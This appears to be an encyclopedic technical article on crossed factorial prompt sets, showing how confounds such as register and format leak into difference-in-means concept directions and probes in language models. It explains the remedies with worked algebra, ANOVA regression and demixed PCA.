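# Crossed factorial prompt sets for separating correlated concepts in language-model activations

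## Concept directions and how a correlated concept gets into them

A crossed factorial prompt set varies several properties of a prompt and includes every combination of their values. Researchers use such sets to separate a large language model's representation of one concept from its representations of other concepts that usually accompany it in text. These sets are needed because the most common way of locating a concept inside a model can pick up those other concepts as well.

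A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector called an activation, which often has several thousand numbers. Many concepts, such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. A concept direction is the vector along which activations shift when the concept changes. If a prompt goes from polite to rude and nothing else changes, its activation moves, on average, along the direction for rudeness.

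The usual estimate of a concept direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on prompts with and without the concept, records one activation per prompt at a chosen layer and position, averages within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, use a paired form. Each question appears once with an answer that shows the behaviour under study and once with an answer that does not, and the vector is the average difference between the paired activations. Some researchers use a single pair. Others apply principal component analysis to the differences to find the axis of greatest variation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) surveys these methods and adopts the difference in means as the simpler and well-supported one.

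The resulting vector can be used for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations during text generation so that the text expresses more of the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text also expresses anything else the vector encodes.

Researchers also read concepts from activations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a successful probe shows that a concept is readable at a layer, but not which features make it readable. The probe's weights can also differ from the concept direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026)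 distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which stands for the feature in the activation, from the probe vector that measures it. A topic probe ignores register if its weights are at right angles to the register direction, which is possible even when the topic and register directions are not at right angles to each other.

### Factors, cells and confounds

A factor is a property that the author of a prompt set varies on purpose, and its levels are the values it takes. For example, a prompt set might have three factors with two levels each: topic (medicine or sport), register (formal or casual) and format (prose or list). Register is the style of vocabulary and syntax a writer uses to express a given meaning. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) distinguishes four registers for medical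 questions alone: textbook prose, plain language for patients, the shorthand of clinical notes, and colloquial text in lowercase with internet filler.

A cell is one combination of levels, so this set has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. "What precautions should a patient observe after knee surgery?" is medical, formal, prose. "just had my knee done, anything i shouldn't do?" is medical, casual, prose. A request for a goalkeeper's match-day routine, written as numbered points in complete sentences, is sport, formal, list.

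Suppose a researcher wants the direction for medicine and takes the medical prompts from a hospital website and the sport prompts from a fan forum. Most of the medical prompts will be formal and most of the sport prompts casual. Register is then a confound, a property that varies together with the concept under study and could explain the same result. Xenos and colleagues write that differences in topic, style, formatting and response length can remain even in methods built on contrasting pairs.

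Some confounds don't show up when a reader checks the prompts for differences in tone, length or layout. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true from false statements, using simple sentences about which country a city is in. In those sentences, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. Because the true statements were mostly the likely ones, a "truth" direction from this set could just as well be a direction for likely text. When they added "not" to the sentences, the correlation changed to −0.63, because "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false.

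### The arithmetic of mixing

How much of a confound ends up in the direction is a matter of simple algebra. Leave format at prose for now. Code topic as t = +1 for medicine and t = −1 for sport, and register as r = +1 for formal and r = −1 for casual. The activation h of a prompt is then

h = m + t a + r b + t r c + noise

Here m is the average of the four cell means, a is the shift due to topic, and b is the shift due to register. The vector c is the interaction, the part of a cell's mean activation that m and the separate topic and register shifts don't account for. The noise is specific to each prompt and averages to zero within a cell. The formula makes no assumption about how the model combines topic and register, since four vectors can describe any four cell means exactly.

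Let r1 be the mean register code among the medical prompts and r0 the mean among the sport prompts. Averaging over the medical prompts, where t = +1, gives

m + a + r1 b + r1 c

and averaging over the sport prompts, where t = −1, gives

m − a + r0 b − r0 c

Subtract the sport average from the medical one, and m drops out:

difference in means = 2a + (r1 − r0) b + (r1 + r0) c

The researcher wanted 2a. The register term disappears only if r1 = r0, that is, if the medical prompts are on average exactly as formal as the sport prompts.

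For the hospital website and the fan forum, suppose the counts come out like this:

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 90 | 10 |
| Sport | 10 | 90 |

The mean register code is r1 = (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8 for medicine and r0 = (10 − 90)/100 = −0.8 for sport. These sum to zero, so the interaction term cancels and the difference in means is 2a + 1.6b. If a and b are at right angles and both have length 1, this vector has length √(4 + 2.56) ≈ 2.56. Its cosine with b is 1.6/2.56 ≈ 0.62, where 0 would indicate a clean topic direction and 1 a pure register direction. Its cosine with a is 0.78. Register accounts for 39 per cent of the vector's squared length.

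Milder imbalances do less damage, though not negligibly less:

| Formal share, medicine / sport | Difference in means | Cosine with a | Cosine with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 2a | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% / 40% | 2a + 0.4b | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 75% / 25% | 2a + 1.0b | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 90% / 10% | 2a + 1.6b | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 100% / 0% | 2a + 2b | 0.71 | 0.71 |

These figures assume equal lengths, which isn't guaranteed. If register shifts activations three times as far as topic does, the 90/10 split gives a cosine of 0.92 with b, and even the 60/40 split gives 0.51. A small imbalance in a property that shifts activations strongly can therefore distort the direction more than a large imbalance in one that shifts them weakly.

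The vectors a and b also need not be orthogonal. If their cosine is 0.3, then even a topic direction with no register mixed in has a cosine of 0.3 with b, and the 90/10 split raises it to about 0.76. So a researcher who finds that the topic and register directions overlap cannot tell from this alone whether the prompts were badly matched or the model represents the two concepts in similar directions.

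When one set is more unbalanced than the other, the difference in means also includes the interaction. If 90 per cent of the medical prompts and half of the sport prompts are formal, the difference is 2a + 0.8b + 0.8c. If format also varies, it adds a term by the same rule. For example, if lists make up 70 per cent of the medical prompts and 30 per cent of the sport prompts, the difference gains 0.8d, where d is the shift due to format, plus any interactions between format and the other factors.

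By the same rule, a property that is uncorrelated with the label does not get into the direction. Mishra and colleagues trained probes for medical correctness only on textbook-style questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Every training prompt had the same register, so register could not correlate with the label and b dropped out. They then tested the probes on the same held-out facts in the three other registers. AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct item scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, fell by about 0.10 on average, so register disturbs correctness probes fairly mildly. It fell by 0.21 when the same probes were tested on a different collection of medical exam questions. Mishra and colleagues argue that such comparisons across datasets are hard to interpret, because style, subject matter and the way people wrote the wrong answers all change together.

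### What the mixing does to steering

Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a confound into training data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two training sets of the same size. One kept the natural proportions of topics, and the other drew about 90 per cent of its examples from a single group. They computed each steering vector as the concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concept means, a method closely related to the difference in means. In the skewed set, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the overrepresented topic, and its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is persuasive evidence that this component caused the loss, rather than some other defect of the skewed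 examples. However, the experiment covered only ten concepts, and a deliberate imbalance is easier to find and subtract than an unsuspected one.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) contains an example of unplanned confounding. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, had to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). It answered "entailment" every time, scoring nearly perfectly on rules for which this is the right answer and zero on the others. Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's mean activation on failures from its mean activation on successes and used the difference as a steering vector. Because success correlated almost perfectly with the correct label, the vector was mostly a direction for the label.

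Steering with the vector made the model answer "contradiction" to many entailment problems as well. It raised accuracy on the contradiction problems to 100 per cent but cut accuracy on the entailment rules from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent. Testing only the contradiction problems would therefore have made steering look like an improvement in the model's reasoning. Using the first principal component instead of the difference in means lowered entailment accuracy similarly, to 44.2 per cent. Only this model shows the effect clearly. A larger model, from the Qwen family, started at 45.2 per cent on the entailment rules, too low for the test to mean much, and rose to 74.2 per cent under steering.

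Milder mixing may be the norm. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that, for some concepts, spurious biases contribute substantially to how well steering works on a given input. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a difference-in-means vector from a set of biomedical questions steered the model towards a broad mixture of unrelated topics.

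### Why more prompts do not help

Collecting more prompts in the same proportions does not correct the estimate, because the coefficients depend on the proportions r1 and r0, not on the number of prompts. With the same 90/10 and 10/90 split, increasing the prompts per topic from a hundred to ten thousand still gives 2a + 1.6b. The larger sample reduces only the random error in the difference, which falls from about 0.14σ to 0.014σ if the noise in one coordinate has standard deviation σ.

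Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a general version for models in which the effects of two groups of variables add up. If an estimate leaves out the second group, it includes whatever part of that group's effect the first group can predict. In the medical example, topic predicts a register code of 0.8t, so the estimated effect of topic includes an extra 0.8b for each unit of t, or 1.6b between t = −1 and t = +1. The bias vanishes if the two groups are independent. In simulations, it persisted as the training set grew and was larger when the omitted effect was stronger. Including register in the analysis can remove the mixing even with the 90/10/10/90 prompt set, though the estimate becomes less precise.

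Stability under resampling is therefore poor evidence that a direction is free of correlated concepts. Braun and colleagues found that, with 200 to 500 training examples, vectors from different random samples of the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99. When they kept the examples but changed the prompt type, by adding an instruction, worked demonstrations or a ready-made answer, the cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Confounding is probably not the only reason for these differences, because the researchers recorded the activation at the answer for some prompt types and just before it for others, and the model may represent a behaviour differently at those two points. Still, vectors this different cannot all be the single direction for the behaviour, even though each is reproducible.

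### Why a trained probe has the same weakness

A trained probe can pick up a correlated concept, just as an average can. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the probe gives the true label a low probability, and any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss. In the 90/10/10/90 set, register predicts topic so well that a probe with all its weight on b and none on a would classify 180 of the 200 prompts correctly. It would also score about 90 per cent on new prompts from the same two websites, so the usual check on held-out data would not show that the probe was using register instead of topic.

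Logistic regression, the standard training method for linear probes, is closely linked to the difference in means. If all weights start at zero, the probe initially gives every prompt a probability of one half. With equally many prompts in both classes, the loss then falls fastest in exactly the direction of the difference in means, so the first step of training moves the weights along 2a + 1.6b.

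Later steps can reduce the share of register. A convenient case to calculate is linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference in means for the way activations spread out within each class. Let a and b again be orthogonal and of equal length, let the noise be the same in every direction, and let s be the length of b divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The weights are then proportional to a + k b, with

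k = 0.8 / (1 + 0.36 s²)

where 0.36 is the variance of the register code within each topic (1 − 0.8²). When the noise is overwhelming, s is close to zero and k is close to 0.8, as in the plain difference in means. At s = 1 it is 0.59, and at s = 3 it is 0.19. If the activations show the topic clearly, register has little to add and the probe puts little weight on it, but k never quite reaches zero.

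Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features occupy separate coordinates and are enough for 100 per cent accuracy. Their proof concerns a max-margin classifier, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. (Logistic regression on separable data tends towards the same boundary if training continues long enough.) If the correlated feature also separates the classes, at least among those nearest examples, giving that feature a little weight moves the boundary further from them, so the classifier with the widest margin uses it.

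Marks and Tegmark give a different argument for preferring the difference in means to trained probes. They consider a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from that feature and so misses the truth direction, whereas the difference in means finds it. The argument depends on that independence, so it does not cover confounding. When the second feature correlates with the label, the difference in means includes that feature's direction with the full coefficient r1 − r0.

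### Good accuracy from the wrong features

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied how much real probes rely on such correlations, using an image classifier, ResNet50, rather than a language model. They trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, on the activations from 50 images with the object and 50 without.

They then tried to train a probe for horses without showing it a horse. They ran the ordinary horse probe on more images without horses and kept 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They labelled these false positives "horse", trained a second probe to distinguish them from ordinary horse-free images, and tested it on real images with and without horses. Across the 148 objects, probes trained on false positives averaged 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and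 50 per cent for guessing. The directions of the two kinds of probe had a mean cosine of 0.62 (the match with the worked example above is a coincidence), compared with 0.44 for the probes for sink and toilet, two different objects that tend to appear in the same rooms.

The ordinary probes may have learned more about horses than the gap of only seven points suggests. False positives are not random images. Some may contain things that look like part of a horse, and a feature that responds to four legs and a mane is not spurious in the way that a feature for grass is. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that moving activations along the probe direction for "dog" raised the classifier's scores for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, whereas an irrelevant direction would raise them near 50 per cent of the time. The ordinary directions combine the object and its surroundings, much like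 2a + 1.6b.

In a second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the object. Accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55 for the ordinary probes and from 0.80 to 0.54 for the difference in means, both close to chance. Some of this fall may have come from the pasted images looking odd rather than from the loss of helpful backgrounds. But accuracy fell only from 0.63 to 0.59 for probes trained with outlines of the objects, which pushed them towards the object itself. These probes were the most accurate in the comparison after the swap, although they had been the least accurate before it.

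Trained classifiers became more accurate as the number of training images grew, while the difference in means did well with few images but didn't improve with more. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If a spurious feature is present in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to account for it. More varied data can therefore help a trained classifier in a way that it can't help a difference in means, provided the data contain enough exceptions.

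The same errors can occur with language models. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that probes meant to detect whether a prompt was testing the model mostly responded to the format of benchmark questions.

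## How a fully crossed set separates the effects

The difference in means includes a register component proportional to r1 − r0, the gap in average register between the medical and sport prompts. A researcher who writes the prompts can set that gap to zero with a balanced crossed set, in which every combination of levels occurs equally often. Half of the prompts on each topic are then formal and half are casual, so r1 = r0 = 0, and the difference 2a + (r1 − r0) b + (r1 + r0) c reduces to 2a.

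Removing both unwanted terms requires an even split between registers within each topic, not just equal proportions across topics. If three quarters of the prompts on each topic were formal, r1 and r0 would both be 0.5, so the register shift b would cancel but the interaction c would remain, with a coefficient of 1.

### Why every other term cancels

With format as a third factor, coded f = +1 for lists and f = −1 for prose, the activation of a prompt is

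h = m + t a + r b + f d + t r c + t f e + r f g + t r f u + noise

Here d is the shift due to format, and c, e, g and u are the interactions. As with two factors, the formula requires no assumptions about the model.

The topic effect is the average of the four medical cells minus the average of the four sport cells. The grand mean m is in both averages, so it cancels. The term t a adds +a to one average and −a to the other, so it contributes 2a to the difference. Every other term contains r, f or both.

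Any term that contains r, such as r f g, sums to zero over the four medical cells. These cells form two pairs that differ only in register: formal list with casual list, and formal prose with casual prose. Within each pair only r changes sign, so the term's two values cancel. The same is true of the sport cells. A term with f but no r cancels in pairs that differ only in format. The argument covers any number of two-level factors, because every term except m and t a contains the code of some factor other than topic.

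The other effects don't change the topic estimate, even if register shifts activations ten times as far as topic does. The estimate still has random error. With 25 prompts in each of the eight cells, there are 100 medical and 100 sport prompts to compare, so this error is the same as for 200 prompts that vary in topic alone. The same 200 prompts also give the register and format effects with the same precision.

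The vector a, the main effect of topic, is half the change from sport to medicine, averaged over both registers and both formats. The effect within any one register or format may differ from this average.

### A worked example with eight cells

Suppose activations had only two coordinates and the eight cells had these means:

| Topic | Register | Format | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Formal | List | (8, 9) |
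| Medicine | Formal | Prose | (10, 7) |
| Medicine | Casual | List | (6, 3) |
| Medicine | Casual | Prose | (8, 1) |
| Sport | Formal | List | (4, 7) |
| Sport | Formal | Prose | (6, 5) |
| Sport | Casual | List | (2, 5) |
| Sport | Casual | Prose | (4, 3) |

The grand mean is (6, 5). Each main effect is half the difference between two averages of four cells:

| Factor | Mean where the code is +1 | Mean where the code is −1 | Half the difference |
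|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | (8, 5) | (4, 5) | a = (2, 0) |
| Register | (7, 7) | (5, 3) | b = (1, 2) |
| Format | (5, 6) | (7, 4) | d = (−1, 1) |

The difference in means for topic is therefore 2a = (4, 0). If the set had contained only prose prompts, in the proportions of the hospital website and the fan forum (90/10 and 10/90), the difference would have been 2a + 1.6b = (5.6, 3.2).

Averaging four matched comparisons gives the same answer, (4, 0). Going from sport to medicine changes the mean by (4, 2) in formal lists and formal prose, and by (4, −2) in casual lists and casual prose. The changes differ between registers because topic and register interact, with interaction vector c = (0, 1). The other three interactions are zero. A set with only formal prompts would have avoided confounding by register, but it would have given (4, 2), the effect of topic in formal text.

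### The same calculation as a regression

A regression estimates the grand mean and all the effects in one step. Its input is a table with one row for each cell, a column of ones for the grand mean, and a column of codes for each effect. The column for an interaction is the product of the columns of its factors.

| Cell | 1 | t | r | f | tr | tf | rf | trf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, formal, list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
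| Medicine, formal, prose | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Medicine, casual, list | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Medicine, casual, prose | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sport, formal, list | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sport, formal, prose | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sport, casual, list | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sport, casual, prose | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

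Call this matrix X, and let H be the matrix with the eight cell means as rows. The model is H = XB, where the rows of B are the vectors m, a, b, d and the interactions. Each coordinate of the activation gets its own regression, and all of them share the same X. The least-squares solution is

B = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀH

Two columns are orthogonal if their products, added up over the rows, come to zero. For t and r the products are 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, and the sum is zero. The same holds for every other pair of columns. Each column multiplied by itself gives 8, so XᵀX is 8 times the identity matrix and the solution reduces to B = XᵀH / 8. The row for topic is then

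a = (sum of t times the cell mean over the eight cells) / 8

which is half the difference in means again. For the first coordinate this is (8 + 10 + 6 + 8 − 4 − 6 − 2 − 4) / 8 = 2.

Because the columns are orthogonal, a researcher can also leave out the interaction columns, or the register column, without changing the estimate of a. Camacho, Ezenarro and colleagues (2026) state the general condition in *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data*. If all cells have the same number of observations, any column of one factor is orthogonal to any column of another factor and of their interactions, so each effect is estimated independently. In the 90/10/10/90 set, the products of t and r add up to 160 over 200 prompts, a correlation of 0.8, so the estimate of a depends on whether the model includes register. The same problem occurs in milder form whenever cells are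 uneven.

The meaning of the coefficients depends on the codes, and many statistics packages use 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. If the regression includes the interactions and codes sport, casual and prose as 0, the topic coefficient gives the topic direction for casual prose only, here (4, −2), rather than the average across registers and formats, (4, 0). Without the interaction columns, 0/1 codes give (4, 0) in a balanced set.

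A factor with three levels needs two columns. Camacho and colleagues describe sum coding, in which the second level gets (1, 0), the third gets (0, 1) and the first gets (−1, −1). The two columns are not orthogonal to each other, but in a balanced set they are orthogonal to the columns of the other factors. The coefficients of these two columns are the vectors for the second and third levels, and the vector for the first level is the negative of their sum.

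### Factors with many levels

With many levels it is easier to work directly with averages. The functional ANOVA decomposition (from "analysis of variance") generalises the ±1 formula to any number of levels. Suppose topic has four levels: medicine, sport, law and cooking. The decomposition has these parts:

- The grand mean is the average activation over all cells.
- The vector for a level, such as law, is the mean activation of all law prompts minus the grand mean.
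- The interaction vector for a pair of levels, such as law and formal, is the mean activation of formal law prompts minus the grand mean, the vector for law and the vector for formal.
- Interactions among three or more factors are what remains of a cell mean after subtracting all the simpler terms.

The terms add up exactly to the cell mean by construction. The difference between two level vectors is the difference in means between the prompts at those two levels, because the grand mean cancels. For a factor with two levels, the level vectors are +a and −a.

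*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to prompts that contain three months. In a typical prompt, a conference runs from 13 January to 13 March, and the model has to supply the date that is the same length of time after 13 May. The three months vary independently over all twelve values, which makes 12³ = 1,728 cells, and the researchers repeat the set with ten combinations of name, noun and day. They split the activation at the last token into a mean, three terms for single months, three for pairs and one for the triple.

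They also prove that each term averages to zero over any factor it depends on, and that any two different terms are orthogonal on average over the set. For instance, the four topic vectors add up to zero because each is a deviation from the average of the four topics. This also explains why the topic and register terms are orthogonal on average. Every topic occurs equally often among the formal prompts, so the topic vectors average to zero there, and so does their dot product with the vector for formal. The same is true of the casual prompts, so the dot product of the topic and register vectors averages to zero over the whole set.

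The mean squared distance of the cells from the grand mean therefore equals the sum of the mean squared lengths of the terms. In the worked example, the mean squared lengths are 4 for topic, 5 for register, 2 for format and 1 for the interaction. They sum to 12, which is the mean squared distance of the cells from the grand mean, (6, 5). Topic thus accounts for 33 per cent of the variance among the cells and register for 42 per cent.

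Arora and colleagues use the cancellation to obtain a vector for the gap between the first two months, which isn't a level of any one factor. They average over all prompts with a given gap, such as two months, and subtract the grand mean. Each month still appears equally often in each of the three positions within that group, so the single-month terms vanish, as do the other interactions, leaving only the effect of the gap. Subtracting one gap's vector from another's gives an ordinary difference-in-means steering vector.

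### The subspace of a concept

A concept with two levels has one direction, and a concept with more levels has a subspace, the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding its level vectors. The level vectors add up to zero, so each is the negative of the sum of the others, and k levels span at most k − 1 dimensions. Four topics, for example, span at most three dimensions. An interaction between factors with k and l levels spans at most (k − 1)(l − 1) dimensions.

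In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), six embeddings with 16 coordinates each represent three variables with two values each. After centring, the six vectors span at most five dimensions, which split into two for the variable, one for the value and two for the interaction.

Principal component analysis of a matrix whose rows are the level vectors gives a basis for the subspace. The first component is the direction in which the levels differ most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they differ most, and so on up to k − 1 components. Camacho and colleagues describe the same procedure for chemical measurements, under the name ANOVA simultaneous component analysis. Computing the level vectors first restricts the components to differences between the levels, whereas principal components of the raw activations would follow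 whatever varies most, which could be register or format.

*Beyond Language* (2026) does this for 18 concepts that each appear in several surface forms. It averages each concept's activations over all forms and instances, then keeps the leading principal components (at most 17) of the 18 averages. As a control, it averages over concepts instead to get a subspace for surface form.

A concept with k levels needs at most k − 1 dimensions, and it may need fewer. Degrees of formality, for example, may lie almost on a line. But averages over few prompts are noisy, so the level vectors will usually fill all k − 1 dimensions even when the concept occupies only one. Principal components of the level vectors don't show this noise, because they are computed only from the averages. Camacho and colleagues therefore recommend projecting the leftover variation of the individual observations onto the same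 components. If the levels overlap in the resulting plot, the component doesn't clearly separate them.

### Orthogonal codes and overlapping directions

The word "orthogonal" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Crossing makes the columns t and r, which have one number per cell, orthogonal. It doesn't affect the angle between the vectors a and b, which have one number per coordinate of the activation. In the worked example, the columns are exactly orthogonal, but a = (2, 0) and b = (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.45.

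Arora and colleagues prove the first kind of orthogonality. For two-level factors, the dot product of a prompt's topic and register terms is t r (a · b). The researcher's choice of prompts makes t r average to zero over the set, so the dot product also averages to zero, whatever the model's value of a · b.

The distinction matters when someone uses a direction to read a concept. Projecting the cell means on a amounts to taking their first coordinate. The topic difference in this score is 4, as it should be, but formal prompts also score 2 higher than casual ones on average, and lists score 2 lower than prose. The projection therefore depends on register even though the estimate of a does not. For example, it doesn't separate formal prose about sport from a casual list about medicine, because both score 6.

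A reading without interference needs a vector at right angles to b. Subtracting from a its component along b gives (2, 0) − 0.4 × (1, 2) = (1.6, −0.8), which points the same way as w = (2, −1). On the four prose cells, this vector gives the following scores:

| Prose cell | Projection on a | Score with w |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, formal | 10 | 13 |
| Medicine, casual | 8 | 15 |
| Sport, formal | 6 | 7 |
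| Sport, casual | 4 | 5 |

With w, formal and casual prompts both average 10, while medicine averages 14 and sport 6. The remaining differences within each topic come from the interaction. Format still interferes, since w · d = −3. This is unavoidable in two dimensions because no nonzero vector is at right angles to both b and d. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which leaves much more room for such a vector.

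Avoiding interference from b reduces the signal from a. If θ is the angle between a and b, a reading vector of length 1 at right angles to b picks up at most sin θ of the length of a. This is 89 per cent at a cosine of 0.45 and 44 per cent at a cosine of 0.9. In the second case, if the noise is equal in all directions, it is 2.3 times as large relative to the signal as it would be for a reading vector along a. If a and b lie on the same line, no vector at right angles to b picks up any of a. A crossed set would still estimate both vectors correctly, but they couldn't be used to tell the two concepts apart.

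Steering should use a rather than w, because w = 1.25a − 0.5b, so adding w to an activation moves it towards casual text as well as medicine.

### Encoder and decoder axes

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. A neuron in the frontal cortex often responds simultaneously to a stimulus, the animal's decision and the time within a trial. To separate these influences, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, look for two sets of axes for each factor. The decoder axes are used to estimate the factor from the activity of all neurons. The encoder axes are the directions in which the factor changes that activity. In a language model, a corresponds to an encoder axis, and a vector like w corresponds to a decoder axis.

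Demixed PCA starts from the ANOVA decomposition. Let X now be the matrix of centred activations, with one column per prompt, and let X_topic be a matrix of the same size in which each activation is replaced by the vector for its topic. The method chooses a decoder D and an encoder F that minimise

‖X_topic − F D X‖²

The decoder reduces each full activation to a few numbers, and the encoder turns those numbers back into a vector, which should come as close as possible to the topic vector. In a balanced set the loss splits into two parts:

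‖X_topic − F D X_topic‖² + ‖F D (X − X_topic)‖²

The first part is the topic variation that the axes miss. The second is everything else that leaks through, including register, format, interactions and noise. Ordinary principal component analysis does not penalize this leakage, because it is fit to reconstruct X itself without using the labels.

The solution starts by regressing X_topic on X, which gives the matrix A = X_topic Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹. The leading principal directions of A X are the columns of F, and D = Fᵀ A. For noisy data, Kobak and colleagues add a penalty on large weights and choose its strength by cross-validation.

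For the four prose cells, this procedure gives an encoder along (1, 0), the direction of a, and a decoder along (5, −2). The decoder differs slightly from w because the method also treats the interaction as interference, which reduces leakage from the interaction but lets in a little from register. For a two-level factor in a balanced set, the decoder points in the same direction as the weights of linear discriminant analysis. With more levels, the methods differ because discriminant analysis spreads the levels as far apart as possible, while demixed PCA is also designed to preserve their relative distances.

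In an earlier version of the work, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) measured how well this separates the factors. They used recordings from 832 neurons in monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip. For each neuron or component, they computed the share of variance that came from its largest single source. This share averaged 0.55 for individual neurons, 0.76 for ordinary principal components and 0.97 for demixed ones. They also tried an older method that uses regression coefficients as axes, and pointed out that it can't separate factors whose axes are far from orthogonal. Those coefficients correspond to a and b here, so projecting activations onto the vectors fitted by the ±1 regression has the same problem.

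Across four datasets, Kobak and colleagues compared 277 pairs of encoder axes that belonged to different factors and found that 38 pairs (14 per cent) were significantly non-orthogonal. Most pairs are close to orthogonal because, as the 2014 version explains, random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly always are. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But activations don't fill their space evenly, so the directions for two unrelated concepts in a language model may overlap by more than that. *The geometry of cognition*, a review of such methods by Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), treats near-orthogonal dimensions as a way for brains to reduce interference between signals.

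Researchers have also used demixed PCA on language models. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) uses it to find the subspace that encodes the length of a string, then removes that subspace from the activations. Removing it in early layers made the model perform poorly. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) applies demixed PCA to embeddings of spoken narratives, some retelling Cinderella and others describing a routine, to separate progress through a narrative from the type of narrative.

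Moving and reading directions can look very different. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computes both for six dimensions of what it calls functional metacognition, including risk. The six mean-difference vectors share one dominant component, which the paper attributes to a general signal that someone has modified the prompt. The weights of the six trained probes are almost orthogonal, with cosines in a large Qwen model that average 0.05 and never exceed 0.15. The paper concludes that the probes reveal structure that subtracting means would miss. That conclusion is fair for reading directions, but orthogonal probes don't show that the six concepts move activations in orthogonal directions. The shared component also looks like a confound, because the "high" prompts for every dimension seem to be the modified ones. Adding neutral modifications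 to the baseline prompts would be one way to cross modification with the concepts.

### Position and context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, a paper first posted in 2023, applied the decomposition to ordinary text. Their factors were the position of a token and the sequence it belongs to, which they call its context. No one has to write special prompts for this, because every sequence of a given length has a token at every position, so the two factors are crossed automatically. Each activation splits into

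h = global mean + position vector + context vector + residual

The position vector is the mean activation at a position over all sequences, minus the global mean. The context vector is the mean activation over all positions in a sequence, minus the global mean. The residual contains the interaction between position and context, the noise, and the effect of the particular word at that position. The interaction can't be separated from the noise because each cell contains only one activation.

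Song and Zhong measured the position and context vectors in several models, using 6,400 sequences. The position vectors spanned far fewer dimensions than there were positions, about 11 in GPT-2 and about 9 in Llama 2, and in many layers they formed a smooth spiral. The context vectors clustered by document and topic. The average cosine between position and context vectors was 0.04 to 0.05 in GPT-2, about 0.15 in BLOOM and between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2, depending on the text. Averaging over a crossed table works whatever the angle between the two sets of vectors, so their near-orthogonality in GPT-2, which is much weaker in Llama 2, is a finding about the model.

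Later work applied the method to other factors and other parts of the network. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) computes position vectors for each layer's output and for the queries, keys and values inside the layer. It uses these vectors to study how models handle their context window, the text they can process at once.

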